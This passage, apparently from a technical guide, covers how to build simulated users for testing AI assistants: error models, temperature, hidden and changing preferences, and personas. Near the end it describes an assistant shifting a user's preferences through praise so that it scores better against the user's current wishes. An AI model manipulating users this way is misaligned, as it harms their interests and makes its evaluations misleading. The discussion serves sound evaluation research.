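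The remaining two rules let the teacher avoid choosing. It skips the question if even the better option has a utility below some threshold, and it declares a tie if the two utilities differ by less than another threshold. In a conversation, these would be "neither of those" and "either is fine". Such responses affect the error rate even though they aren't errors themselves, because a user who calls close options a tie can't pick the worse one.

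The rules can also work together. Lee and colleagues' program first checks for a skip, then for a tie, then makes a Boltzmann choice, and finally flips the answer with probability ε. If the Boltzmann step goes wrong with probability $p$, the overall error rate is

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

because a flip turns right answers into wrong ones but also rescues some wrong ones.

Lee and colleagues tried each rule separately on four robot tasks. Their two learning algorithms often did badly when the teacher made uniform errors or Boltzmann choices. Ties and skips did much less harm, and on a hard task with a four-legged robot they even helped. The experiment can't show which of the first two rules is worse at the same error rate, because the uniform teacher erred on 10% of comparisons, while the error rate of the Boltzmann teacher, with β = 1, depended on how far apart the clips were.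 The researchers also didn't fit any of these settings to people, and they write that perhaps no single rule models real behaviour exactly.

### One error rate, two different users

To compare the rules fairly, the designer has to hold the error rate fixed. For example, a user might face three choices between two options, with utility gaps of 0.25, 1 and 3. One version of the user follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, and the other makes uniform errors at the same average rate. The user's average utility loss on each choice is the error probability multiplied by the gap.

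| Utility gap | Boltzmann: error | Cost | Retest agreement | Uniform: error | Cost | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.11 | 51% | 25% | 0.06 | 62% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 | 61% | 25% | 0.25 | 62% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.14 | 91% | 25% | 0.75 | 62% |
| Average | 25% | 0.17 | 67% | 25% | 0.36 | 62% |

Both users are wrong a quarter of the time, but the one with uniform errors loses twice as much on average. Most of the extra loss comes from the easiest choice, which the Boltzmann user rarely gets wrong. An assistant could gain at most the user's average loss by overruling the user, so the choice of rule can determine whether overruling looks worthwhile.

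Retest agreement is much less sensitive to the rule. A user gives the same answer twice if they are wrong both times or right both times, so agreement on a choice with error probability $p$ is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The averages, 67% and 62%, are hard to tell apart without a lot of data. A user with a systematic error would score 100%, however serious the error.

The two users' losses would still differ if a designer adjusted each rule to match the 77% agreement that Jenke and King found in surveys. On these three gaps, a Boltzmann user with β = 2 and a uniform user with an error rate of 13% would both match that figure, but the uniform user would lose 0.19 per choice and the Boltzmann user 0.07.

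### Errors that depend on how the options look

Two options can differ a lot in value and still be easy to mix up, such as two flights with nearly the same number on different days. The Boltzmann rule takes only the values into account. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fixed ε with a function $N$ that gives each pair of options its own probability of a flip. In their similarity rule,

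$$N = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{d^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two clips, calculated from the robot's recorded positions and movements. A variant measures distance after a neural network has compressed each clip into a short list of numbers. Their magnitude rule makes flips more likely when one clip has much larger forces in the robot's joints, on the theory that jerky movement confuses a human judge. Their margin rule flips the pairs that the learning algorithm currently rates as closest, and their hybrid rules mix this with one of the others, using a weight α between 0 and 1:

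$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{feature score} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{uncertainty score}$$

Li and colleagues tested the rules on three simulated robots, with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of answers wrong. The main learner was RIME, an algorithm designed to detect and remove wrong answers. At 10%, errors that depended on features or on the learner's own estimates led to lower robot scores than uniform error did in 20 of 24 comparisons. All four exceptions involved the same two-legged robot. At 40%, scores were lower in 16 of 24 comparisons. Scores varied widely between the five runs in each condition, so many of the individual differences could be chance.

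In most conditions on all three robots, at least one algorithm with no error filter did better than RIME. This is probably because RIME was designed to catch errors that look out of place, and errors concentrated on particular kinds of pairs look like a real preference. An assistant that learns to spot a simulated user's random slips could have the same trouble with real users.

Errors with a pattern can also do less harm than uniform ones. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model as the teacher in a pole-balancing task. The model gave the wrong answer 45.8% of the time, but the robot still learned to balance the pole fairly well, scoring −201 (closer to zero is better). With uniform errors at the same rate, the score was −2,237. The model's mistakes were mostly on pairs of nearly identical images, where a wrong answer does little to mislead the learner. With two larger models,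 which made far fewer mistakes, uniform errors gave better scores, but the researchers ran those conditions only once.

These rules are only loosely related to human error. The margin rule depends on the learner's uncertainty, which a real user can't know. It also flips every answer below its cut-off, and the similarity rule does the same whenever $d$ is less than 1. Someone who can't tell two options apart should still be right half the time, but these simulated teachers are always wrong in such cases, so a learner could do well by reversing those answers. A designer can avoid this by capping $N$ at one half. Li and colleagues leave it to future studies with people to measure how often such errors occur.

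### Estimating β and the uniform rate

If a designer wants a simulated user to err like people on some task, the rule's settings have to come from people's choices. An overall error rate isn't enough to determine them. On the three gaps above, all of these users err 25% of the time:

- β = 1 with no uniform error
- β = 2 with a uniform rate of 13%
- infinite β with a uniform rate of 25%

They differ on the easiest choice, the one with a gap of 3, where they would make about 5, 13 and 25 mistakes in 100 repetitions. When the gap is very large, Boltzmann errors almost disappear, so any remaining errors show the uniform rate. How quickly errors become rarer as the gap grows then gives β. Error rates at two gaps are enough to calculate both numbers, and a third tests the shape of the curve. The choices must come from the same person, or from people with the same preferences.

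Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, works out when a researcher can infer β (which he calls α) from choices. Under the Boltzmann rule, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another equals β times the utility gap. If the utilities are known and differ within at least one set of options, only one value of β fits. Multiplying all utilities by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so Helzner fixes the scale by setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1. If the user makes no errors in the data, the best-fitting β is infinite, and the researcher needs a prior assumption about plausible values.

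In Helzner's simulations, increasing the number of choices from 25 to 50 reduced the typical error in the estimate of β by 27%. But the user's beliefs and utilities were still hard to estimate separately from the same choices, because different combinations of the two predict nearly the same behaviour. This is a serious problem when the data come from people, though not when a designer checks a simulated user, because the utilities are already in a file.

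Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais separated the two kinds of error in a field experiment. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reuses their data. Applicants to a call centre chose between a standard office job and one with a different arrangement, such as working from home, at varying wages. Some took the less flexible job even when it paid $5 an hour less. Mas and Pallais used the number who did this to estimate that 25–30% of applicants were inattentive and chose at random. They removed this share before fitting a curve to the rest. Someone who chooses at random is right half the time, so a 25–30% share corresponds to a uniform error rate of about 13–15%.

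The estimate assumes that nobody would give up $5 an hour for a fixed schedule in an office, which may not be true. The slope of the curve is even harder to interpret. If applicants never made mistakes and each had an exact price for working from home, the share choosing that job would still change gradually with the wage as long as their prices differed. A smooth curve across many people therefore doesn't show that any one of them is noisy.

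The same problem affects the most direct comparison of β between people and language models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same risky choices to 360 people and 20 models. When the odds were written out, the best-fitting β for people was 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses, the lowest value the researchers allowed. When people saw lists of past outcomes instead, β was 7 for both gains and losses. Because the study treated all 360 people as one population, a β of 0.01 for losses could mean that each person was guessing, or that half of them firmly preferred one option and half the other.

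The estimates also depend on what else is in the model. Ge and colleagues first tried a standard model with a separate parameter for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. When a choice involves only losses, raising loss aversion has the same effect as raising β, so the two can't be estimated separately from such choices. People appeared extremely averse to risk under that model, but similar to most language models under a version with separate βs for gains and losses, and both versions fitted about equally well. A designer therefore has no standard human β to copy, and needs repeated choices by individuals on the task at hand to estimate one.

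### Why sampling temperature is no substitute

Language models already have a setting for randomness, and its formula looks very like the Boltzmann rule. A model gives each possible next word a score $z$ and picks a word with probability proportional to

$$e^{z/T}$$

where $T$ is the sampling temperature. The score measures how likely the word is to come next in the text, whereas a Boltzmann user's choice depends on how much they want each option. Raising $T$ therefore makes the model's wording more random without tying its mistakes to the user's preferences.

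Suppose the model playing Davis must write either "return" or "exchange", and gives "return" a probability of 99.9% at $T = 1$. Doubling the temperature raises the chance of "exchange" to only 3%. An error rate of 25% would need a temperature of about 6.3, but the rest of her message would become gibberish at a much lower temperature. The model might also assign the same probability to $42.00 being more than $41.64 as to $54.04 being more than $41.64, so Davis would err equally rarely on both comparisons.

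*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) found this problem in an experiment on how people and a model interpret sentences. The model's answers were nearly identical when sampled repeatedly at a temperature of 1. When a model puts almost all its probability on one answer, sampling at that temperature rarely produces a different one. In *CogGym* (2026), also at a temperature of 1, repeated answers from GPT-5.2 had 72% of the variability that people showed on the same questions, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus. The same setting would therefore produce very different simulated users depending on the model.

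Higher temperatures don't reliably help. In a word-association task, *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that the models' answers varied less than those of 100 people at every temperature tested. Qwen's answers hardly varied even at a temperature of 2. Raising the temperature also generally made the answers less typical of people. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested three models on sets of survey questions, and all three matched the relationships between people's answers less well as the temperature rose above its default. Developers using GPT-5-mini can't change the temperature, which is fixed at 1, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026).

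Temperature can affect how reliably a model chooses, but a designer can't know by how much without measuring it for each model and task. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, simulated nine experiments on business decisions with older models that don't reason before answering. Adjusting temperature and related settings brought the spread of answers closer to people's, sometimes substantially, but even a perfect match in spread wouldn't show that the errors fall on the same choices as people's. Helzner fitted β to choices by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at five temperatures each, and detected an effect of temperature in two of four tests.

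### What models do without an error rule

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, tested how much human-like variability language models show without an added error rule, and how much more prompting can add. They used an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The seller can set a reserve price, the lowest price at which the item will sell. If only one bid is above the reserve, the winner pays the reserve, and if none is, the seller earns nothing.

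The researchers ran 40 simulated sellers on each of three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gave each seller the age, gender and field of study of a real participant. In each of 60 rounds, the seller set a reserve price from 0 to 100 and then saw the profit. The number of bidders was 1, 4, 7 or 10.

People's reserve prices had a standard deviation of 23.3. The models' prices varied much less, with standard deviations of 7.6 for Claude 3.7, 8.4 for Claude 3.5 and 11.7 for GPT-4o. The researchers tried temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and the prices stayed much the same. When they repeated an experiment with the same settings, the results correlated above 0.99.

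Feng and colleagues conclude that the models are closer to rational profit-maximisers than people are, but the models' reserve prices were further from the best price. Standard auction theory puts that price at about 42 or 63 in this experiment, depending on how much bidders tend to value the item but not on how many bidders there are. People's prices averaged 27, while the models' averages were between 16 and 23. The models priced consistently, but too low. They still earned slightly more than people, about 33 to 34.5 per round against 32.8, probably because some people set extreme prices and lost the sale.

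The errors also followed different patterns. People kept raising the reserve price as the number of bidders grew, to nearly 40 with ten bidders, while the models' reserves levelled off between 20 and 26 once there were four bidders. Adding random noise to the models' prices would widen their spread but wouldn't reproduce the rise seen in people.

Feng and colleagues then prompted the models to either seek or avoid risk. Telling them to seek risk raised their prices, while telling them to avoid it had little effect. The prices stayed tightly clustered in both cases.

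The models did better when they were shown the first 30 rounds of a real person's prices and asked to continue in the same way. The researchers measured the gap between each model's later prices and that person's with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The distance fell from 0.62 to 0.31. When they told the model to use the history but aim for profit, the distance was about 0.40, and adding an explanation of the theoretically best strategy made no real difference. Even the closest imitations varied less than people did. The measure also doesn't account for the order of the prices, so a model could get a distance of 0 while making its mistakes in different rounds from the person it copied.

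A second task, in which the models decided how many newspapers to stock before knowing demand, gave similar results. The models ordered close to the best quantity with little variation. Copying a person's history made them more human-like, but they still differed from people.

The models in this study are now old, but newer ones still appear to have the same problem. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 reached the maximum β of 1,000 for gains, more than ten times the human figure, even though it ran at a temperature of 1. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both above 800. These models reason before they answer, and a comparison of related open models suggests that training in mathematical reasoning makes them so consistent. A more capable model may therefore need an added error rule more than an older one did.

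The call-centre data support the same conclusion. Saxena and colleagues gave the job choices to eight language models in November 2026. As the wage gap changed, the share of people choosing each job shifted gradually, but the models mostly switched abruptly from one job to the other. Almost none of the models' choices looked inattentive.

Saxena and colleagues also tested decision models, a new type of AI model that returns a probability for each option in a fixed-choice question instead of writing text. The best one followed the human curve more closely than any of the language models did. A simulator could draw the user's choice from these probabilities and let a language model write the message. But the probabilities describe how a population divides. A 70% chance of working from home could mean that each person chooses it seven times in ten, or that seven people in ten always choose it.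 To simulate a single user's mistakes, the program still needs that user's utilities and an error rule.

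## Giving the user incomplete self-knowledge and changing preferences

An error rule makes the simulated user depart from a stored ranking, on the assumption that the user knows this ranking and keeps it for the whole conversation. People often don't know their own preferences, or change them partway through. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time may not know that boots come in different widths, may be wrong about their own size, or may decide halfway through that they care more about weight than waterproofing. Each of these cases needs different records in the simulator and a different response from the assistant, though designers often group them together as "evolving" or "underspecified" preferences.

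### Four conditions and three records

For each preference, the simulator should keep three records. The true preference is what the user would want if they knew everything relevant. The believed preference is what they think they want, and the stated preference is what they have told the assistant. The boot buyer's records could look like this:

| Condition | True | Believed | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|
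| Known but unsaid | Under $150 | Under $150 | Nothing yet |
| Unknown | Wide fit | Nothing | "No idea", if asked |
| Misstated | Size 10 | Size 9 | Size 9 |
| Changed | Waterproof, then lightweight | Waterproof, then lightweight | Waterproof |

An assistant can find out the budget by asking. Asking about width doesn't help until the assistant has explained why width matters. Asking about size misleads the assistant, because the buyer confidently gives the wrong answer, and only something like measuring their feet would correct it. The buyer's answer about waterproofing was right at the time but is now out of date.

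A user can also misstate something they know correctly. The buyer might mistype their size, which is a one-off error, or name a budget below their real limit to get a better deal.

The language model playing the buyer should receive the believed preferences and the conversation so far. The true preferences should stay hidden from it, like Mei Davis's utilities, so that it can't reveal the buyer's mistake. The program keeps the true record for scoring, and copies an entry into the believed record when the buyer would learn it from the conversation. To change a preference, the program updates both records at once and logs the old value, the turn and the cause. The model then receives the new value along with what the buyer said earlier, so the buyer can announce the change or leave the assistant to notice it.

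### A shopper who learns what to want

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, built simulated shoppers who at first know only a few of their own preferences. They used real customers' histories from a clothing shop, a film site and a book site. Each shopper's target is the last item one of these customers bought or rated highly, and the target's features are the shopper's true preferences. A clothing target has about 37 relevant features on average, and the shopper starts out aware of about four.

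The researchers borrowed a classification of features from economics. Shoppers can state their preference on a search feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They recognise what they like on an experience feature only when they see examples. For a credence feature, such as viscose or lyocell fabric, they need a technical explanation. Each turn then goes as follows:

1. A language model reads the assistant's message and picks out the questions, examples and explanations, along with the features each one covers.
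2. The program adds a feature to the store of known preferences if the message covered it in a suitable way. A question unlocks only search features, an example unlocks search and experience features, and an explanation unlocks search and credence features.
3. The language model writes the shopper's next message from the preferences now in the store, and never sees the others.

After at most five turns, the assistant searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The language model picks one using only the store and the assistant's report. The assistant succeeds if that item is the target.

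Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but only 27.6% of the time with these shoppers. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when a question could unlock any feature and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations. None of the five models tested offered technical explanations, so the credence features stayed locked. The shopper's ignorance also made the final choice less accurate. On clothing, GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations 65% of the time, but the shopper picked it only 56% of the time.

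To check the design against people, the researchers asked 25 participants to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, a participant could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. This supports the idea that examples and explanations help people answer. But any written preference counted, and people can explain choices they never made, so the study doesn't show that participants had found something they really wanted.

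The simulator also differs from this study by sorting features according to purchase history. A feature value that a customer chooses more often than its share of the catalogue would predict becomes a search feature, and one they rarely choose becomes a credence feature. This makes the author's name a credence feature for all 100 simulated readers, although few real readers need a technical explanation to say which authors they like. Some of the assistants' failures may therefore come from this classification.

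The unlocking rule is also generous because a single mention is enough. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini's item descriptions with full lists of catalogue features, the share of preferences in the store rose from 44% to 61% and success rose from 36% to 46%, although a real shopper would probably skim such a list.

The researchers call this process constructing preferences, but their simulator models the discovery of existing ones. The target fixes every preference before the conversation begins, so the assistant can't make the shopper want a different neckline. The shopper's store of preferences also never shrinks, so the shopper can't forget or revise one.

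*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for writing and drawing, and explicitly describes it as a model of discovery. Its simulated user has a tree of wishes running from vague to specific, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat. Each wish is undiscovered, emerging or discovered. A user with an emerging wish for a pet might say "maybe a smaller animal?", and several near misses from the assistant can together lead the user to discover the wish. Asking these users more questions can make an assistant perform worse. When the researchers prompted a small Llama model to help users discover what they wanted, its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%, because it mostly asked questions the users couldn't yet answer.

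Kim and colleagues also looked for reversals among 75 people who wrote a story, poem or essay with an assistant. Only four conversations contained a reversal, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme. A language model chose which conversations the researchers checked, so they may have missed some reversals. Still, a simulated user that discovers preferences but never reverses them seems a reasonable approximation for a 15-minute writing task, though perhaps not for months of use.

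### A user who holds preferences back

In *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark with 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios, the language model playing the user sees every preference from the start, along with rules for revealing it. One shopper wants protein powder for at most $45. The rules include:

- **Dairy-free:** say so only if asked.
- **Non-GMO:** admit to being flexible only if the assistant has trouble finding it. Satisfaction without it is 4 out of 10, a number the shopper never discloses.
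- **Strawberry flavour:** accept vanilla, but only after the assistant says that strawberry isn't available.
- **A 19-serving pack:** mention this only if the assistant brings up that size.

The benchmark calls the last of these a triggered preference, because the user is supposed to realise they want it only when they hear about it. Before the assistant sees a reply, a second call to a language model checks it against the full instructions and the conversation. If the user has revealed something too early or accepted a product that breaks a firm requirement, the simulator rewrites the reply, up to five times.

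The researchers tested whether the simulator, GPT-5.1, followed the rules. When it was supposed to withhold a triggered preference, it did so in 99.7% of shopping cases and 95.7% of travel cases. But when the assistant mentioned the right value, the simulator revealed the preference only 78.2% of the time in shopping and 75.0% in travel. An assistant can therefore mention the right value and still lose points because the user doesn't reveal a preference that counts towards the score.

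In travel, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest assistant tested, scored 0.88 on preferences it only had to ask about and 0.65 on triggered ones. The simulator's failure to reveal some triggered preferences could explain much of this gap, since the second score is 74% of the first, close to the simulator's 75.0% revelation rate. In shopping, the scores were 0.80 and 0.23, a much larger gap than this failure can explain, although the shopping scenarios contain only about 35 triggered preferences in total.

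None of these rules makes the user change their mind. The model has the information about the 19-serving pack from the start but can reveal the preference only under a strict condition, which looks like discovery from the outside. The shopper who moves to vanilla still likes strawberry best and has only learned that it isn't available. *ACCORD* gives full marks for vanilla, which is fair only because no assistant could have found strawberry.

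### A liking the model makes up

In *Beyond expert users*, *DiscoverLLM* and *ACCORD*, the designer decides beforehand what the user could come to want. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *RecUserSim*, object that people aren't always aware of their own preferences and that a predefined list can't capture this. They simulate diners, each with a profile and a memory, who ask an assistant for restaurant recommendations. If the assistant recommends something outside a diner's known preferences and the language model judges that the diner would like it, the model adds it to the diner's memory as a new preference. For example, a diner who likes spicy food might hear about a Sichuan restaurant and like Sichuan food from then on.

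This is improvisation, because no true preference existed before the recommendation. Nobody can check whether the model discovered the right one, and the same recommendation might produce a different reaction in another run. The assistant also gets credit too easily, since simulated users tend to be more agreeable than people and any suggestion the model likes becomes something the diner wanted.

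The evaluation doesn't test this mechanism separately. Chen and colleagues generated 500 conversations with each simulator and had GPT-4o compare them on six qualities, such as naturalness and realism. When all the simulators ran on the same model, *RecUserSim* won more often than two earlier ones on all six. The researchers also compared its ratings with those of six people, who judged 100 conversations from each of two versions of a Huawei food assistant. The people's average recommendation score rose from 2.06 for the demo to 3.53 for the released version. *RecUserSim*, running on GPT-4o, gave 2.04 and 2.59, which ranks the versions in the same order but shows just over a third of the improvement.

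A designer could keep some of this flexibility by having a model rate a large set of restaurants for the diner before the conversation and hiding the ratings from the model playing the diner. If the diner then discovered a new liking, a researcher could check it against the ratings.

### Scheduled changes

In a revision, the user changes a preference they really held. Researchers usually simulate revisions by scheduling them. *EvoArena* (2026) gives about 85% of eligible preferences a plan with one to five updates, and stores the value before and after each one. *CAPTURE* (2026) includes sudden changes, gradual changes spread over three to five events, and users who switch back and forth between two earlier preferences.

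A schedule works only if the language model playing the user follows it. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) audited 100 messages in which a simulated user changed its request and found that 96% followed the schedule. It also found that when the simulated user repeated its complete final request near the end of the conversation, the earlier changes no longer measurably hurt the assistant's performance, because the assistant didn't have to keep track of them.

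*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks to find out how often people's preferences change. Every two weeks, participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events analysed, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

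That percentage depends heavily on the cut-off. It would be 69.6% if a one-point move counted, and 6.6% if only moves of four points or more did. People also change their answers to repeated questions when nothing has happened, and the researchers didn't subtract this baseline change. They could estimate it from their own data, since some of the planned events didn't happen. Most participants also worked in data annotation or AI training, so the figure may not apply to other users.

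The researchers used the result to set a 15% chance that a life event changes a simulated user's preferences. The user mentions the event but not the new preference, and the assistant has to choose which of five replies fits what the user now wants. On a sample of 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra was right 27.0% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, even when they received only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. Testing with simulated users who always state their changes therefore overestimates how well an assistant keeps up with changing preferences.

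However, a life event doesn't always make the new preference clear. When three people saw the old preference and the user's account of the event, the majority chose the intended new preference on 86.7% of 60 questions. On the rest, an assistant could reason sensibly and still be marked wrong.

Scripting only large, occasional changes in preference also leaves out smaller ones. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* compares the topics that real and synthetic users engaged with on consecutive days, using a score that is 0 if the topics are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Real users averaged 0.63 and synthetic users 0.17. This suggests that scripted users are too static between their big changes, although a change of topic isn't necessarily a change of preference. Someone can read about cooking on Monday and football on Tuesday without changing their mind about either.

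### A simple rule for random revision

A designer can add small movements with a preference that drifts. The following rule is an illustration, with numbers that don't come from data on people. A traveller is choosing between a cheap flight with a stop and an expensive nonstop flight. They put a weight $w$ on price and $1-w$ on convenience. The cheap flight scores 1 on price and 0 on convenience, and the nonstop flight the reverse, so the traveller prefers the cheap one whenever $w$ is above 0.5. After each turn, the program updates the weight:

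$$w_{t+1} = 0.6 + 0.8\,(w_t - 0.6) + \varepsilon_t$$

The weight drifts around 0.6. It keeps 0.8 of its deviation from one turn to the next and receives a random shock $\varepsilon_t$, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the long run, the weight has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{1-0.8^2}} \approx 0.167$$

The switching point of 0.5 is 0.6 standard deviations below the average, so the traveller prefers the nonstop flight on 27% of turns.

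A program that drew a fresh weight from the same distribution every turn would also put the weight below 0.5 on 27% of turns, but the user's preference would switch more often. Once the drifting weight is below 0.5, it stays there on the next turn 69% of the time, compared with 27% for fresh draws. Each time the user starts to prefer the nonstop flight, that preference lasts 3.2 turns on average with drift and 1.4 turns with fresh draws.

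Retest agreement also differs. With drift, the traveller gives the same answer 83% of the time on neighbouring turns and 63% of the time ten turns apart. With fresh draws, agreement is 60% however far apart the turns are. Only drift reproduces the human pattern, in which people agree less with an earlier answer the more choices they have made since.

This rule always pulls the weight back towards 0.6, so it produces temporary changes. To make a lasting change, the program would move the centre, for instance to 0.4 after the traveller gets a pay rise.

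### Telling a changed mind from a mistake

Suppose the traveller asked for the cheap flight earlier and now asks for the nonstop one. The assistant has to infer whether the weight changed or an error rule altered the choice, but the program's logs show which happened if they record the two separately.

One way to tell a changed mind from a random error is to ask again on the next turn. A drifting traveller whose weight has fallen below 0.5 will repeat the request 69% of the time. A traveller who always prefers the cheap flight but errs at random on 27% of turns will repeat it 27% of the time. If the assistant initially considers the two equally likely, a repeated request raises the probability of a changed mind to 72%.

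A user who makes the same request every time may still be making a systematic error. Some travellers always ask for a "direct" flight because they think it means nonstop, but airlines also use the word for flights that stop without changing flight number. The assistant can detect this misunderstanding by showing the itinerary, since a traveller who misunderstood the word will object to the stop, while one who no longer minds stops won't.

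A user can also want different things in different settings without having changed. *CAPTURE* treats this as a separate case, in which both preferences remain valid and the conversation's topic determines which one applies.

Finally, the language model may have broken its instructions. *Drift No More?* (2025) gives an example from τ-bench in which a simulated airline customer is told not to reveal their date of birth but gives it partway through the conversation. Nothing in the customer's stored preferences changed, so the researcher should treat this as a fault in the simulator and leave the conversation out of the results.

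### Which preference should score the assistant

If the user is ignorant or mistaken, the true preference should decide the score. An assistant that buys size 9 boots for someone with size 10 feet has failed, even if the buyer asked for size 9. When the true preference changes, the researcher has to choose which version to score against. In the flight example, the cheap flight's advantage over the nonstop one is $2w-1$. Suppose the weight $w$ is 0.6 when the traveller gives instructions, 0.45 when the assistant books and 0.55 the next day. The advantage is then 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, so booking the cheap flight is right by the first and last weights but wrong by the weight at the time of booking.

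Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight ways of choosing and find flaws in all of them. They use the example of Bob, who at first doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one is worth +100.

Scoring each moment by Bob's preference at that moment favours converting him, because the total is positive after three showings. Scoring every moment by his final preference is worse, because even a single showing then scores well. Scoring by his initial preference protects him from conversion, but the same rule would keep serving conspiracy theories to someone who started as a believer and later had doubts.

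Another option is to use the preferences Bob would have had without the assistant. That allows natural changes but gives the assistant no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached otherwise, as a good teacher does. The most cautious rule allows only actions that every possible version of Bob would consider at least as good as doing nothing. In his case and many others, that rule permits only doing nothing.

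For a short task such as booking a flight, the most defensible standard is the preference the user holds when the assistant acts, as long as the assistant didn't cause that preference to change. Researchers should also report the score under the initial preference, so that readers can see whether the result depends on which preference is used.

### When the assistant causes the change

An assistant can change what people want without their objecting. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people moved their rankings closer to those of a personalised AI, but the researchers detected no change in how they rated the AI. A satisfaction survey can therefore miss the assistant's influence. That influence isn't necessarily harmful, because some of the movement may have come from people learning something useful.

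Simulators differ in how much they let the assistant influence the user's preferences. In *Beyond expert users* and *ACCORD*, the assistant can't create a preference, so neither can test for manipulation. In *RecUserSim*, a recommendation can make the simulated diner like something, and that liking then justifies the recommendation. An assistant trained on the diner's approval could learn to push whatever the model playing the diner tends to approve. *CAPTURE* counts only the user's own words as evidence of a preference. This is sensible, but it doesn't help if the user is repeating an idea from the assistant.

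Carroll and colleagues define an assistant as influencing a user's preferences if those preferences would have developed differently had the assistant done nothing. Nobody can observe both outcomes for a real person, but a simulator can run the same user twice with the same random shocks, once with the assistant's effect on preferences switched on and once with it off. Any difference between the runs then comes from the assistant.

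Suppose an assistant that always books nonstop flights also praises them, and each turn of praise lowers the traveller's weight on price by 0.02. That is only a fifth as large as a typical shock, so it would be hard to notice in a single conversation. But the long-run average weight falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the traveller now prefers the nonstop flight on 50% of turns instead of 27%. The assistant appears almost twice as good at giving the traveller what they want if we score it by their current preference, but it is still right only 27% of the time if we use the weights from the run without praise.

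## Using personas to vary how users behave

Designers can also vary simulated users through persona conditioning, which means giving the language model a description of the person it plays or examples of how that person writes. This can be as simple as adding "you are impatient" to the prompt. An impatient Mei Davis might write shorter messages and complain when the assistant is slow. She might also pick the exchange over the return more often, but studies of simulated customers have mostly measured how a persona sounds and how well the assistant handles it, rather than how it affects the user's choices.

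### Traits written by hand

*ECom-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-support assistants, gave its simulated customers three hand-written traits: calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague, in all eight combinations. The assistant, GPT-4o, succeeded 58.3% of the time with calm, patient, clear customers and 40.0% with angry, impatient, vague ones. Averaged over the other traits, vagueness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, impatience by six and anger by between two and three. Vague customers leave out details the assistant needs, which angry customers can still supply. The researchers picked 20 tasks on which personas matter a lot, so the effects on ordinary tasks are probably smaller.

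*AgentWorld* (2026) gives each user a score from 0 to 1 on each personality dimension, drawn at random around an average that the designer sets. The program then translates the score into one of five levels from very low to very high. A user with 0.1 for agreeableness and 0.9 for neuroticism is confrontational and easily upset. These scores are less precise than the rationality parameter β because no formula connects them to the probability of any choice. Their effect depends on how the language model interprets the description, which varies widely between models.

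Models told to play a customer in a particular mood may exaggerate it, which Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) call directive amplification in *RealUserSim*. They measured this on τ-bench, whose instructions often include a mood. For example, a customer named Davis is sad and in debt. They ran the tasks with and without these directions, using six models to play the customer. When told to be extremely distraught, Llama 3-70b wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o just said it was really upset.

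| Model playing the customer | Measure | With mood directions | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70b | Acted-out gestures, such as sobbing | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Acted-out gestures | 19.4% | 10.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Frustration words | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Frustration words | 16.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Average message length | 1,218 characters | 514 characters |
| GPT-4o | Frustration words | 1.2% | 0.9% |

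Without the mood directions, the assistant's average success rose from 61.4% to 68.4% on the shop tasks but barely changed on the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that hand-written directions make the tasks artificially hard. But exaggeration doesn't explain the pattern across models. Success rose most (16.7 points) with GPT-4o as the customer, although GPT-4o hardly exaggerated, and only 1.8 points with GPT-5-mini, which exaggerated a great deal. The directions may have mattered because they affect more than tone. Removing "be insistent", for example, also changes what a customer does after a refusal.

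### Scripted behaviours

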